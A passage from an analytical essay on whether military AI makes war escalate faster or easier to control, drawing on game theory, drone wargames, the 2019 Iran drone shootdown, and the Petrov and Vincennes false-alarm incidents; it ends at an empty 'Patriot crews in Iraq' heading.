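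Restraint also becomes harder to interpret. Limits such as Schelling's river depend on what each side expects of the other. When a crewed warship stops at a line, its enemy can infer that a captain, and probably a government, decided to stop there. If a swarm stops at the same line, the enemy may wonder whether it stopped because of a policy, a low battery or a software quirk that the next update will remove. Johnson thinks AI is adding new rungs to Kahn's escalation ladder, and shortcuts between them, while rivals have no shared idea of where drones or cyber weapons belong on it. Scharre argues that in peacetime, governments can count each other's ships and tanks but can hardly compare swarming algorithms without fighting, so each may believe it would win.

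Schelling's "threat that leaves something to chance" would also work less well. In War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, Johnson argues that greater speed and less human involvement make crises more random. Brinkmanship, in which a government frightens its enemy with a shared risk, requires that the risk last long enough for somebody to back down, so more randomness doesn't necessarily help. A risk that turns into a disaster within 5 minutes is just as dangerous but leaves almost no time to bargain.

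Uncertainty about intent can also help. If both governments want a way out, one can blame a software failure and the other can pretend to believe it, which spares both some humiliation. I expect this to work once or twice in a crisis, while tempers are still fairly cool. After several such malfunctions, the other government should suspect that they are deliberate. The Economist's leader recommends more direct lines between people in countries that distrust each other, which could at least help the explanation arrive in time.

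### The delegation game

The usual reason given for removing human approval, despite these dangers, is that rivals might do it first. Bob Work, then US deputy secretary of defense, said in 2016 that the United States would not let machines make lethal decisions, and would delegate authority only for things faster than human reactions, such as cyber or electronic warfare. But he admitted that a rival might be more willing to delegate, and that the Pentagon would then have to decide how to compete. Scharre recalls Work asking how the United States should respond if its competitors built "Terminators" that made bad decisions faster. The Economist's editorial predicts that armies without AI will lose to armies with it.

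A simple game shows the problem. Two rivals each choose whether to keep human approval for their weapons or delegate to machines. The scores are illustrative, higher scores are better, and each pair lists this side's score first.

| | Rival keeps approval | Rival delegates |
|---|---|---|
| **This side keeps approval** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **This side delegates** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If the rival keeps approval, delegating scores 4 instead of 3, because faster weapons win. If the rival delegates, delegating scores 2 instead of 1, because this side avoids being the slower one. Delegating is better either way, so both sides delegate and score 2, although both would have preferred the 3 they'd get if both kept approval. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. It can happen even if neither side is aggressive or stupid. Even perfect trust wouldn't prevent it, because a government that was certain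 of its rival's restraint would still gain by delegating.

Now suppose delegating alone is riskier, because the machines might shoot down an airliner or mistake a sun glint for an attack and start a war, so its payoff falls from 4 to 2.5. A government that expects its rival to keep human approval then does better by keeping it too, which earns 3. Mutual restraint becomes an equilibrium, meaning that neither side can gain by abandoning it alone. But mutual delegation is still an equilibrium too, because a government that expects its rival to delegate gets 2 by delegating and only 1 by keeping approval.

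Which of the two happens depends on trust. If *p* is the probability that the rival will keep approval, the expected score is 3*p* + 1(1 − *p*) for keeping approval and 2.5*p* + 2(1 − *p*) for delegating. Keeping approval is better only when *p* is above two-thirds. A government would therefore have to be fairly confident that its rival will keep approval, even though it probably can't see how the rival's software is set.

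It is a little odd, though, to let accidents lower only the 4, because two delegating forces would have more accidents than one, and accidents between two fast systems are the ones that could escalate out of control. If mutual delegation were worth only 0.5, and the other scores stayed at 3, 2.5 and 1, each side would do better to keep approval whatever its rival did, and neither would need to trust the other.

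The game that governments face may therefore depend on the weapon. Automating nuclear launches on both sides would be so dangerous that a government might well prefer to keep human approval even if its rival did not. According to the Economist's leader, the five big nuclear powers agree that only humans should be able to launch a nuclear weapon. The temptation to automate would be greatest for a country that doubts it could retaliate, as *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) also argues. With small drones, one mistake does much less harm and speed may decide the fight, so the original prisoner's dilemma seems to fit better.

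Governments also act on their own estimates of accident risk, which will probably be too low. Scharre notes that people often trust automation too much, as some Tesla drivers have, with fatal results, and that militaries don't really know what works until they fight. A navy can measure the benefits of speed in every exercise, but it can't measure how its drones would interact with a foreign swarm until they meet one. So the 4 will look better supported than the reasons for lowering it.

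Governments may also delegate without deciding to. In an article, Project Ploughshares describes human control eroding through small changes in how people frame, speed up and carry out decisions. An officer who approves each shot may later approve a list of targets, and after that a mission. Each change saves some time, and none looks like a decision by the navy to hand over the war. Project Ploughshares also questions whether the faster tempo is necessary, quoting the academic Zena Assaad's phrase "fabricated fear of falling behind". If speed doesn't win the fight in question, the advantage that creates the dilemma doesn't exist.

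### Which decisions need machine speed

Intercepting missiles clearly requires machine speed. If several missiles are approaching a ship from different directions and an officer must approve each shot, the ship may sink. Cyber defence is similar. In Scharre's view, AI can already act faster than human defenders there, and software doesn't have to wait for fuel or ammunition.

Purely defensive speed is also the least worrying kind. Shooting down a missile doesn't kill anybody or give the enemy much to avenge, so in the terms of the feedback example, the answer is close to zero. But the boundary between defence and attack is blurred. Altmann and Sauer point out that some automatic defences can also attack the source of incoming fire. If that source is a launcher on the enemy's mainland, a system the navy bought to protect its ships could carry out the first strike on the enemy's territory.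 In cyberspace, the code that blocks an intruder and the code that breaks into his network to stop him may differ by only a few lines.

A president can spend an afternoon deciding whether to open a new front or strike a capital and lose very little by waiting, because armies take days or weeks to assemble and a capital is a fixed target.

How much delegation would speed up a war also depends on how long the weapons take to arrive. Suppose two governments are firing missiles at each other that take 15 minutes to land, and each government needs 5 minutes to decide on its reply. One exchange takes 20 minutes. Replacing the leaders with software that decides in 5 seconds would cut this to about 15 minutes, so an hour would contain about four exchanges instead of three. The governments would gain little speed for giving up control of the war. For drones whose shots land in 5 seconds, the same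 change would cut an exchange from just over 5 minutes to 10 seconds, about thirty times faster. Flash wars are therefore much more plausible between forces that are very close together, or in cyberspace, where distance hardly matters, than between governments trading long-range strikes.

The argument has other limits, some of which its supporters acknowledge. Altmann and Sauer say that their escalation mechanisms would not operate against an enemy without autonomous weapons, so most recent wars provide little evidence for or against them. No two armies have yet fought with large cooperating swarms. The case therefore rests on analogies with markets and reasoning about incentives, which are reasonable arguments but not evidence. Scharre thinks militaries still have choices about how they use the technology. Scharre and Depp report in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (2026) that nuclear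 operations are "clearly taking a back seat" in the Pentagon's adoption of AI, well behind planning and intelligence analysis.

A flash war could still lead to a slower war. Suppose the drones in the strait fight for 5 minutes, leaving a destroyer burning and 200 sailors dead. Humans in both governments then have hours to decide what to do. But the conflict is now much bigger than it was that morning, both publics are furious, and the two sides have incompatible accounts of who started it. The strike on the capital would still need human approval, but the president would be much more likely to give it.

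AI may also have shaped the president's options by then. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* warns that automated systems could narrow leaders' options and so make escalation harder to manage. If staff have spent the afternoon using the planning software to rank targets, the president may see five ways to strike back and no proposal for a ceasefire, because nobody asked the software for one.

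## The case that AI makes war easier to control

The software that lets two drone fleets exchange fire every 10 seconds could also give a president more time to check a missile warning. In most arguments for optimism, AI would speed up or improve something leaders need to keep a war limited. The people who make these arguments study nuclear warning, drones or wargames, and most of them also see dangers. Only the argument about losing uncrewed aircraft has experimental support.

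### More minutes for the president

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who was a senior Pentagon official from 2022 to 2024, sets out arguments for and against the idea that AI could give leaders more time to respond to a missile launch. Faster missiles leave less time between launch and impact, but software that recognised a launch sooner would restore some of it. Horowitz borrows the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between quick, intuitive judgement and slower, deliberate reasoning. With a few more minutes, a leader could reason more deliberately and might be less likely to order a hasty strike in response to a false alarm.

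The president has only the time left over from the other steps to decide how to respond to a missile launch, so speeding up one of those steps by a few minutes can double it. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that a missile lands 15 minutes after launch. Sensors and staff need 4 minutes to confirm the launch, the briefing takes 3, and sending and carrying out an order takes 5. That leaves the president 3 minutes to decide. If software cuts the confirmation to 1 minute, the president has 6.

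But the president may not get those minutes, because the military might use them to prepare more strike options, or to launch earlier and save more of its missiles. Johnson (2024), in *Revisiting the ‘stability–instability paradox’ in AI-enabled warfare*, quotes the political scientist Robert Jervis's point that better brakes would not make the game of Chicken safer, because the drivers would go faster to frighten each other as much as before. Johnson expects governments to respond to AI in nuclear command systems in the same way, adjusting their behaviour until a crisis is as dangerous as they want it to be.

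Jervis's comparison to Chicken fits a crisis in which both governments are trying to look reckless, but it applies much less to a false alarm outside a crisis. The extra minutes would help then, provided that the software is accurate. Horowitz points out that developers would have to train it on simulated attacks, since there are hardly any real ones to learn from, and that an enemy might hack or deceive it. If the software doubled the president's time to decide but also doubled the number of false alarms, he might be no better off.

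### Seeing what the enemy is doing

Governments often prepare for the worst because they can't see what their rivals are doing. *Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg, 2022) describes "deterrence by detection", a proposal by Mahnken, Sharp and Kim (2020) to use drones to watch a rival's forces and reveal a mobilisation early. The threatened state could then position its own forces, and the rival might call off the attack because it had lost the chance of surprise.

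Constant surveillance could also be reassuring. A navy that can see the enemy's landing ships still tied up in port doesn't have to treat a drone clash in the strait as the start of an invasion. AI would help by reviewing the footage, since thirty drones produce far more video than a room of analysts can watch.

Pictures of forces are much less useful for judging intentions. Johnson gives the example of the Hamas attack of October 2023. Israel had world-class capabilities for intercepting communications but still misjudged both Hamas's capabilities and its intentions, much as it had misjudged its Arab neighbours in 1973. He thinks digital technology has, if anything, added to the fog of war.

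The fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025 supports him. Brookings' *Lessons for the next India-Pakistan war* (2025) calls the battlefield "at times frighteningly opaque". Pakistan denied striking India on the night of 8 May, which made it hard to tell what India's next attack was responding to or whether it was proportionate. Indian media falsely reported that the port of Karachi had been destroyed and that Pakistan's army chief was under house arrest. Both militaries had plenty of modern sensors, but these could not show what each government was saying or what its public believed.

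Good surveillance can also frighten the state being watched. The drones and software that monitor landing ships could also track mobile missile launchers, and a state that thinks its rival can find its nuclear weapons has more reason to use them early. Horowitz doubts that such tracking will soon be good enough for a disarming strike, partly because the launchers would move while the attack was on its way. But a government might fear such a strike even without proof that it would work.

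### Precision and proportion

Accurate weapons can hit a building without killing the people next door, so the side that was attacked should have fewer deaths to avenge. Precision guidance is much older than today's AI, but AI might improve it by recognising targets and spotting civilians.

India tried to use precision to limit its first strikes on 7 May 2025. According to the Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* (2025), India hit nine sites that it linked to terrorism, avoided Pakistani military targets, and called the attack measured and "non-escalatory". Pakistan said the strikes killed 40 civilians, 15 of them children. India said they killed more than 100 terrorists and acknowledged no civilian deaths. Within hours Pakistani forces appear to have shot down several Indian jets, so Pakistan did not regard the matter as closed. Still, the four days of fighting seem to have killed fewer than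 200 people, and two governments can probably stop more easily after 200 deaths than after 20,000.

Accurate weapons may reduce the deaths from each strike, but they also let governments attack sensitive places that they used to leave alone. India showed that it could hit defended air bases, including the one near Pakistan's army headquarters. Brookings expects this to push Pakistan towards mobilising earlier in the next war, which could make it escalate faster. India has also already hit the two most obvious terrorist targets, so after another terrorist attack it may feel that it has to strike something deeper inside Pakistan or more closely tied to the Pakistani state.

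### Nobody in the drone

In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had strayed into its airspace, and Russia publicly ignored the incident. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. Lin-Greenberg uses these two incidents to introduce his theory of "remote-controlled restraint," in which a government has less to avenge, and less reason to cripple the forces responsible, when it loses a machine than when it loses people.

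Two incidents can differ in many ways, so Lin-Greenberg tested the theory with wargames. He held them at Harvard and MIT Lincoln Labs in autumn 2017, according to an earlier account, *Game of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg, 2019). He randomly assigned 28 people with military experience to seven teams, each playing the planning staff of an American air operations centre. In the scenario, the fictional state of Katunia shot down an American reconnaissance aircraft flying over an ally. Four teams learned that the aircraft was an unarmed Predator drone, and the other three that it was a crewed MC-12 and all four people aboard were dead. Everything else was the same, and each team had 30 minutes to recommend a response.

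All three teams that had lost a crew recommended military strikes, and two of them also wanted to send troops into Katunia to bring back the bodies. An officer on one of these teams said "the gloves are off". The four drone teams made jokes, including one about where to bury the survivors, and none of them recommended strikes. They proposed diplomatic protests, fighter escorts for later flights and shows of force.

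Seven teams is a very small sample, but the result would be unlikely by chance. Seven teams can be split into groups of four and three in 35 ways. If the type of aircraft made no difference, and three teams were going to recommend strikes anyway, only one of those splits would put all three in the group that lost a crew, a chance of about 3%.

Lin-Greenberg also surveyed 158 American military officers, who read a similar story and chose one of five responses, from doing nothing to an airstrike on the missile site. On average they chose milder responses when the lost aircraft was a drone. They wanted a stronger response to the loss of a crewed aircraft even if the pilot had been rescued, so deaths don't fully explain the difference. Officers seem to see an attack on a person as a different kind of act, even if the person survives.

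These studies tested a fairly easy case, though, in which the teams dealt with the loss of a single unarmed drone. Even so, several players worried that doing nothing would invite more attacks, and one team threatened to use force next time. Lin-Greenberg expects repeated losses to bring tougher responses, especially from a country with few drones to spare. The players were all American and mostly military, and a politician facing an election might react differently.

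The restraint also applies only to the side that loses the drone. If a drone sinks a patrol boat and kills six sailors, the other side has lost as many people as it would have if a pilot had sunk the boat. Lin-Greenberg (2025), in *The Remote Revolution*, argues that a drone attack is still less of an affront to the victim's honour, and so less likely to provoke an aggressive reply. That seems plausible when the attack damages a warehouse, but much less so when it kills a boat's crew.

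Recent incidents mostly fit the theory. Defence officials in India and Pakistan claimed that the two sides launched hundreds of drones over four nights in May 2025, and according to Brookings neither military reacted with extreme alarm. The Stimson Center found no evidence that either side sent a crewed aircraft across the border. But an aircraft's target may matter more than whether it has a crew. Brookings warns that a drone that knocked out an important radar could still provoke a disproportionate reply.

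### Ten minutes from a strike on Iran

The best-documented real case began at about 4 a.m. on 20 June 2019, when Iran shot down an American Global Hawk, a $130 million surveillance drone, near the Strait of Hormuz. Iranian media said it was in Iranian airspace, while the United States said it was in international airspace (Shahla, Fattah and Talev, 2019). A chronology by the United States Institute of Peace (USIP, 2019) records both sides' statements. President Trump said nobody had been in the drone and that a crew would have made "a big, big difference". He guessed that someone "loose and stupid" had shot it down by mistake, but the head of Iran's Revolutionary Guard Corps said that shooting it down sent a clear message.

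Trump approved strikes on Iranian radars and missile batteries. By his own account, he then asked how many people would die, and a general told him 150. He stopped the operation ten minutes before it was due to begin. KETR's *Trump Says He Called Off Strike On Iran* reported that he did so because he did not think that many deaths were proportionate to the loss of a drone. An official said that planes were already in the air, which Trump denied. The United States responded with a cyberattack and more sanctions.

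This supports Lin-Greenberg's theory, since 150 Iranian deaths would probably have looked less disproportionate if Iran had killed an American crew. Trump's doubt about whether Iran's leaders had ordered the attack may also have helped, because it gave him a reason to treat the attack as somebody's blunder, even though the Revolutionary Guard said otherwise.

But the loss of a machine also nearly led to a large attack on people. The attack did not go ahead because President Trump asked how many people would die and had time to act on the answer. A faster process might have removed that chance. More precise weapons could also have led to an attack, because if the general had said that five people would die, Trump might well have let the strike go ahead. Fewer expected deaths make a strike less provocative but also easier to order, and it isn't obvious which effect is larger.

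Iran's account is less encouraging. Iran said it chose not to shoot down an American patrol plane with 35 people aboard that was flying near the drone. If that is true, the crew's presence protected the plane, and Iran targeted the drone because it had no crew. The shootdown was the third attack on an American drone in two weeks, after Houthi forces in Yemen shot one down on 6 June and Iran fired at another on 13 June.

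### Safer fights and more of them

In another wargame, Lin-Greenberg similarly found that players who thought shooting down a drone was unlikely to bring retaliation were more willing to do it. Governments are also more willing to send drones than crews. MIT News' *How drones are altering contemporary warfare* reports that he calls this a "moral hazard", an insurance term for people taking more risks when they would lose less from a mistake. Russia has repeatedly flown drones into NATO territory, and NATO countries typically try to shoot them down. But when three Russian fighter jets entered Estonian airspace in September 2025, NATO aircraft intercepted them and nobody opened fire. India and Pakistan may be drawing the same lesson from their own drone war. StratNews Global reports that two of the 15 people Reuters interviewed in those countries expect more drone attacks because small-scale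 ones risk neither personnel nor uncontrollable escalation.

A technology that made small wars easier to contain could also make them more common. Strategists recognized this problem long before drones and called it the stability–instability paradox. In 1954 the British military writer B. H. Liddell Hart observed that the hydrogen bomb made limited war more likely to the same extent that it made full-scale war less likely. Glenn Snyder, an American political scientist, developed the idea in 1961. The war in Ukraine may be an example of the paradox.

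Johnson distinguishes two versions of the paradox, which lead to different conclusions about AI. In the "red-line" version, which he says most strategists and policymakers accept, fear of nuclear war limits how far states escalate, so they can fight small wars with a negligible risk of going nuclear. In the "brinkmanship" version, states pick small fights partly because they might get out of hand, as in Schelling's "threat that leaves something to chance", so every such fight carries some risk of nuclear war. Better control mostly means more small wars that stay small if the red-line version is right, but if the brinkmanship version is right, governments will behave like Jervis's drivers and use their better control to push harder.

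Johnson favours the second version. He supports it with two fictional scenarios in which the United States and China stumble into using nuclear weapons over Taiwan. He says they are illustrations, not predictions, so they show that such a war is conceivable but not how likely it is. A historical finding he cites is more persuasive. Alexander George and Richard Smoke, who studied failures of deterrence, concluded that an important cause was the aggressor's belief that it could control the risks. A government with excellent AI might hold that belief more firmly than any government before it.

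Whether the trade is worth making depends on how many clashes occur and how likely each one is to become a major war. This table gives illustrative figures for the chance that at least one clash in a decade becomes a major war, assuming every clash carries the same independent risk.

| Clashes in a decade | Each has a 2% chance of becoming a major war | Each has a 1% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18% | 10% |
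| 20 | 33% | 18% |
| 40 | 55% | 33% |

If AI halves the risk in each clash and the number of clashes stays at 10, the overall risk falls from 18% to 10%. If governments respond by fighting twice as often, the risk returns to 18%. If they fight four times as often, it rises to 33%. Lin-Greenberg's studies suggest that when drones replace crews, the risk per incident falls but incidents become more common. Neither his wargames nor his surveys measure the size of either change, so they cannot show whether the overall risk goes up or down.

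### Software that stops when told

Horowitz notes that tired, angry or badly trained people make fatal mistakes in war, and that algorithms might make fewer. A drone over the strait does not get tired or want revenge. It should also stop fighting promptly. When the two governments agree on a ceasefire, each navy can send one message, and every drone that receives it can cease fire within seconds. An order to people has to pass through several layers of commanders, some of whom may delay it because they think they are about to win.

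This would be valuable, since wars can restart in the confusion of their last few hours. But it depends on the link, which an enemy may have jammed. A navy could partly solve this by making a drone's permission to attack crewed ships expire every ten minutes unless headquarters renews it. The drone could still defend itself. Jamming would then limit what the drones could attack instead of leaving them to follow an old order. But that would also help the enemy, so a losing navy might switch the timer off.

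Drones that run the same software also make the same mistakes at the same time. Suppose that 30 ships' captains each have a 1% chance of misreading a confusing signal and opening fire, independently of one another. There is about a 26% chance that at least one of them will fire, but practically no chance that they all will. If 30 drones replaced them, all running the same program with a 1% chance of misreading that signal, the chance of any mistake would fall to 1%, but a mistake would make all 30 fire at once. The enemy might believe a government that apologised for one captain's mistake, but 30 simultaneous attacks would look very much as if the government had ordered them.

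The value of obedience also depends on the orders. Horowitz argues that autocrats, who tend to distrust their own soldiers, may favor AI because it lets a few loyalists control a large force. An autocrat with nuclear weapons might also want fewer people in a position to refuse a launch order, though such a refusal could be the last thing preventing a catastrophe. Perfectly obedient machines would give a government more control of its own forces without giving the two sides any more control over the war.

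### Rehearsing a crisis

Governments have very little experience of nuclear crises and want to practise handling them. Leo Keay's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, published by the Royal United Services Institute, argues that language models could help. Wargames with human players take up experts' time, so planners can run only a few. Keay gives a model military doctrine, historical cases and lessons from earlier wargames, makes it weigh escalation against restraint, and runs the same crisis hundreds of times under varying conditions. One of his scenarios is a war between the United States and China over Taiwan in 2030.

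He wants to see the different ways a war might go, and does not expect a forecast. In his runs, the first use of nuclear weapons tended to come when one side was about to lose the conventional war in the region, well before its survival as a state was in doubt. A planner might learn from this that a crushing conventional victory is a dangerous moment, and prepare an offer to the losing side in advance. This would partly fix the problem of a president who sees five ways to strike back and no proposal for a ceasefire.

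Keay says that exercises with human players and his own political and military analysis pointed to the same threshold. But he built lessons from human wargames into the simulations, so the two would likely agree even if both were wrong. Hundreds of runs of one model also aren't independent of each other, and may only repeat the assumptions in its training data. The precision of the results can make those assumptions look like measurements.

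Rehearsal could also make war more likely. Planners can use the same simulations to look for ways to end a war and ways to win one. If they keep finding an opening attack that succeeds in simulation, their government may become more willing to try it, and its rival's planners may be finding one of their own.

### Why militaries might hold back

All these benefits depend on governments using AI sensibly. Horowitz gives two reasons to think they might, at least with nuclear weapons. First, leaders dislike limiting their own options, and a president who lets a machine decide when to launch has given up the choice he would most want to keep. Second, militaries want reliable systems, and a warning system that might mistake something harmless for an attack is unreliable. In the United States, the difficulty of testing AI thoroughly enough for critical systems has been a major obstacle to adopting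 it. Horowitz thinks many predictions of disaster assume that governments will ignore these ordinary motives.

These reasons are good but weaker for conventional weapons. A navy wants its drones to work mainly so that they can win, and the delegation game shows how two sensible navies can end up delegating more than either would like. Horowitz also accepts that complicated safety systems sometimes fail or even cause accidents, although militaries are paying attention to this.

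Horowitz expects the danger to change in three stages as people get used to each application. In the first, which he considers the most dangerous for nuclear stability, people overestimate the technology. They stop checking its answers, a habit known as automation bias, and may use it for jobs it can't do.

Disappointment follows, and in the second stage, the "trust gap", people trust the technology too little even though it has improved. In the American Civil War, leading Union generals preferred muzzle-loading guns even though breech-loading and repeating rifles were already mature, which probably made their army less effective. More recently, soldiers in a survey wanted air support from crewed aircraft even when drones could do the same job. Too little trust can also be dangerous in nuclear warning, because an officer might ignore a good system that had correctly identified an alarm as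 false. A little distrust may still be useful there as a safeguard against automation bias.

AI is most likely to make war easier to control in the third stage, which Horowitz calls calibration. By then, experience has taught people roughly when to rely on the machine. The speed of progress also affects the outcome. If progress is slow, militaries will not deploy the technology because they will not think it is ready. If it is fast, reliable systems may arrive before many unreliable ones enter service. The worst case is a pace in between, when militaries are enthusiastic enough to deploy a system whose safety problems nobody has solved.

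The weak point in this scheme is that calibration requires feedback. Weather forecasters find out the next day whether they were right. Nuclear-warning crews can practise on missile tests and space launches, but they can't learn from a series of real nuclear attacks. Software also changes quickly, so an officer who has spent two years learning when to trust a program may have to start again after an update, and perhaps be overconfident again. A crisis could come before officers reach the third stage.

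Horowitz uses the three stages to organise the arguments. He has not measured them, and he calls his graph of them notional. Because nuclear systems still contain so little AI, he finds it hard to make even a weak empirical claim about AI's effect on stability.

### The most frightened state

Horowitz's main thesis is that states confident in their second-strike capability are less likely to automate dangerously. Such automation sacrifices reliability for speed, which a confident state has little need to do because it can lose a few minutes without losing its deterrent.

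The United States fits this thesis fairly well. It has a large submarine force, and its senior officials sound reluctant to put AI in the core of the nuclear system. Russia fits less well because it has a very large arsenal but has announced an uncrewed nuclear-armed torpedo, and Russian sources have discussed uncrewed nuclear bombers. Horowitz suggests that Russia depends more on its nuclear weapons because its conventional forces are weaker than America's. That may be right, but it adds a second condition to the thesis, and with only nine nuclear states there are few cases left to test it on.

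Horowitz names North Korea and perhaps Pakistan as the states most likely to be tempted to automate nuclear launches. This weakens the optimists' case, because a confident state's caution doesn't protect it from a frightened one. If North Korea feared a strike on its leaders, it might set software to launch its missiles whenever sensors indicated an attack. A false alarm could then start a nuclear war, even if the United States kept a human in charge of every nuclear decision.

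A state that gains confidence from AI may also frighten its rival. If American software gets better at finding North Korean missile launchers, American leaders may feel safer and see less need to rush, but North Korean leaders would have more reason to hand the launch decision to a machine.

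## How people and machines have performed when time was short

If North Korea handed its launch decision to software, an officer might still be watching the screens, with a few minutes to spot a false alarm. Several crews have had to do something similar with older machines, with mixed results.

### The Soviet false alarm of 1983

On the night of 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at the command centre for the Soviet Union's early-warning satellites, which had formally entered service only nine months earlier. Shortly after midnight, a computer signalled an American missile launch. A few minutes later it signalled several more, enough to trigger a "missile attack" warning. Petrov's crew checked the equipment and the software and found no fault. But they saw no launch in the picture from the satellite's sensors.

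Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, gives Petrov's other reasons for doubt. Petrov thought an attack out of the blue was unlikely, even in that tense autumn, and that a real one would involve far more missiles. He also knew that the new system was unreliable. He told the higher command post that the alarm was false. In a 2004 interview in the Sun Journal, an American newspaper, he said he had been "not even close to 100 percent" sure, and that the next 15 minutes, which he spent waiting to see whether missiles would land, were terrifying. The satellite had detected sunlight reflecting off clouds over Montana.

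Petrov is popularly credited with saving the world, and *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* claims that nuclear war could easily have resulted if he had trusted the machine. Podvig thinks the danger is "somewhat exaggerated", because much more would have had to go wrong. The alarm had already gone up the chain of command automatically, and officers at several higher levels would have assessed it. In peacetime, Soviet missiles could not physically carry out a launch order until the country's leaders sent a "preliminary command". Even then, according to an earlier article by Podvig's Russian Nuclear Forces Project (2022), Moscow would have waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil before launching.

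Podvig's account is more convincing because he follows the procedure step by step, although he warns that almost no documents about Soviet accidents are available and that much of the evidence comes from memoirs and interviews. The story is at least as good an argument for a slow procedure that still works when one officer makes a mistake as it is for keeping a human in the loop, the lesson people usually draw from it. The Soviet Union could wait because it expected enough of its missiles to survive an attack.

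Other Soviet false alarms support the same conclusion. In the mid-1970s, a malfunction sent about 30 command centres of the missile forces an order to go on combat alert. Only one obeyed, and the rest recognised the mistake. In January 1978, the commander of a radar site in the Far East was showing his equipment to a visiting party official and ran the computer in training mode without telling headquarters. The General Staff received a simulated Chinese attack as a real alarm, and an army command centre cancelled the alarm about seven minutes before the simulated missiles would have landed.

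According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call*, computer tests and worn-out chips produced several false warnings of Soviet attack in 1979 and 1980, and American bomber and missile forces took some alert measures in response. Soviet leaders complained to Washington about the "extreme danger".

None of these alarms came during a war between the two countries, which made them much easier to dismiss. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a warning system always detects a real attack but also gives a false alarm on one night in 1,000. If the chance of an attack on a given night is one in a million, an alarm has only about a 0.1% chance of being real. During a war, when the chance of an attack might be one in 100, the same alarm would have about a 91% chance of being real. Petrov's best argument was that nobody starts a surprise nuclear war with five missiles. An officer a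 week into a war could not rely on that argument.

The procedure that follows the officer's report may also leave less room for error now. Since 2020, Russia's published doctrine has allowed it to use nuclear weapons once it has reliable data that ballistic missiles are heading for Russia. Podvig suspects that this provision is partly meant to keep enemies uncertain and that the basic procedure has not changed.

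### Seven minutes aboard the Vincennes

On 3 July 1988, the crew of the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* misjudged an airliner that the ship's computers had tracked correctly. The ship carried Aegis, the most advanced combat system of its kind, which combined a powerful radar with computers. While the ship was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz, the airliner, an Iran Air flight to Dubai, took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iranian fighters also used. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) reconstructed the next seven minutes from the ship's data tapes and the crew's testimony.

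| Local time | What the ship's systems recorded | What the crew did |
|---|---|---|
| 9:47 | An aircraft at 900 feet, 47 nautical miles away, sending a civilian code | Labelled it "unknown, assumed enemy", as standing orders required |
| 9:50 | About 6,000 feet and climbing, still with only the civilian code | One operator read a military code on a separate device, and the crew began calling the aircraft an F-14 fighter |
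| 9:51 | About 7,000 feet and climbing | Announced that the ship would fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turned away; one officer called out that it might be an airliner |
| 9:53 | Over 11,000 feet and climbing | A petty officer began calling out updates, and soon reported that it was descending |
| 9:54 | About 13,000 feet and climbing | The captain gave the order to fire |

The two missiles killed all 290 people aboard the airliner, according to Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines*.

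The military code probably came from a different aircraft. The operator had set his device to listen toward the airport and had not moved it to follow the airliner, so he may have picked up a fighter on the ground. Another sailor checked the airline timetable but overlooked the flight's listing. In his history *The Fog of War*, Cox (2018), the director of the US Navy's history office, attributes this oversight to the dark control room, a change of time zone and the flight's 27-minute delay.

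The crew's belief that the aircraft was diving is harder to explain. Medical experts who advised the investigators suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which people who have decided what is happening reject information that doesn't fit. Cox attributes the belief to a mix-up over track numbers. The computers had changed the airliner's number from 4474 to 4131 and then given the old number to an American jet more than 100 miles away. When Captain Will Rogers asked about 4474, he heard that it was descending at 450 knots, which was true of the American jet. The official timeline partly supports this explanation. One operator briefly selected track 4474 when its speed was 448 knots, and another officer remembered a speed of 450, although the airliner was flying at about 380. Both explanations could be right, since a crew that expected an attack had little reason to question a report of a fast,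 descending aircraft.

Several people on and off the ship were in the loop, but each relied on someone else to have looked at the data. An experienced officer sat beside Rogers to advise him on air threats and could have checked the altitude on the console in front of him. He said afterwards that he had no reason to doubt the people reporting to him. Rogers also asked his superior, the admiral in charge of American forces in the Gulf, for permission to fire if the aircraft ignored warnings. The admiral gave it, but had no time to verify the ship's report.

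The shortage of time may have been partly to blame. Rogers learned of the aircraft about four minutes before he fired, and General George Crist, who reviewed the investigation, thought Rogers had less than a minute to decide. The first false report of a dive came 20 to 30 seconds before the order. Crist thought the last of these reports may have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that it mattered much. He argued that Rogers would probably have fired even without the mistaken identification, because an "assumed enemy" flying towards the ship stayed an enemy until somebody proved otherwise, and nobody could have done so in time.

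If Crowe was right, his defence is uncomfortable because it means that the standing orders did more harm than any misread number. Under those orders, the crew had to treat every aircraft from Iran as hostile and had only a few minutes to find out that one wasn't. Crist had the orders corrected. The rule mattered as much as the speed, as in the example of two drone fleets answering each other's fire.

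A second American ship had the same few minutes to identify the aircraft. Cox writes that Commander David Carlson of the frigate USS *Sides* concluded that it was an airliner, but said nothing because he assumed that the *Vincennes* had a better picture. The official timeline instead records that he judged the aircraft no threat, partly because of how far from his own ship it would pass, and turned his attention elsewhere. Others aboard the *Sides* did identify it as a civilian flight. Their radar was less capable than that of the *Vincennes*, but they were not under fire. If Cox is right about Carlson's silence, the better radar on the *Vincennes* made the mistake harder to correct, because Carlson assumed its crew knew more than he did and kept the right answer to himself.

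Washington then took weeks to correct its account. Crowe had first told the public that the aircraft was diving, outside its normal air corridor and flying at more than 500 miles an hour. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, the investigators contradicted him on all three points. Cox says Iranians still believe the attack was deliberate.

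The incident did not lead to a bigger war, though. The Iranian gunboats broke off the fight to search for survivors, and about two weeks later Iran accepted a UN ceasefire in its war with Iraq. Iran was exhausted after almost eight years of fighting, so its restraint may be a poor guide to how a stronger country would react.

### Patriot crews in Iraq

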